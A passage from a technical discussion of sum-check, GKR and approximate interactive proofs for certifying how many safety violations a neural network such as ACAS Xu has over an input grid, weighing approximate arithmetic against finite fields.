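Sum-check works on polynomials, but comparisons and ReLUs are not polynomials. Replacing them with smooth approximations would be risky because the errors add up over the whole grid. On the 80-bit ACAS Xu grid, the indicator would have to be accurate to within $2^{-82}$ at every input to guarantee a total error of at most 1/4. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, this accuracy would require a very steep, high-degree polynomial. The required precision also grows with the degree, since $c_d$ is about $2d$.

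An encoder would therefore still split numbers into bits and record intermediate results in a trace. The range checks remain, and an input without a valid trace could still be left out of the count.

The tolerance doesn't cover the network's own rounding errors either. It applies to the sum, but a tiny change in one output can move that output across the safety threshold and change the count by 1. If the indicator describes the fixed-point network, the certificate still needs the margins for fixed-point and floating-point rounding. Covering the inputs between grid points still requires a Lipschitz bound or a similar argument.

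Approximate GKR could avoid the trace. A circuit can use logic gates to evaluate the indicator at every grid input and then add up the results. Each gate's inputs determine its value, so the count cannot omit a grid input. But GKR over a finite field has the same advantage and needs much shorter numbers.

Suppose such a circuit for the ACAS Xu grid has $2^{100}$ gates in 500 layers. With $h = 2$ and a soundness error of 1/2, the explicit formula from Das and colleagues gives a sufficient precision of about seven million bits. The true requirement may be much lower, but a 128-bit prime is enough for the same count in a field. In both cases, it would be infeasible for a prover to evaluate every gate.

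Approximate proofs seem better suited to quantities that change smoothly. If a network uses polynomial activations, for example, its average output over the grid is a sum of polynomial values. The protocol could certify that average for the real-valued network without a separate fixed-point version. Certifying a count of violations takes less computation over a finite field with a suitable prime.
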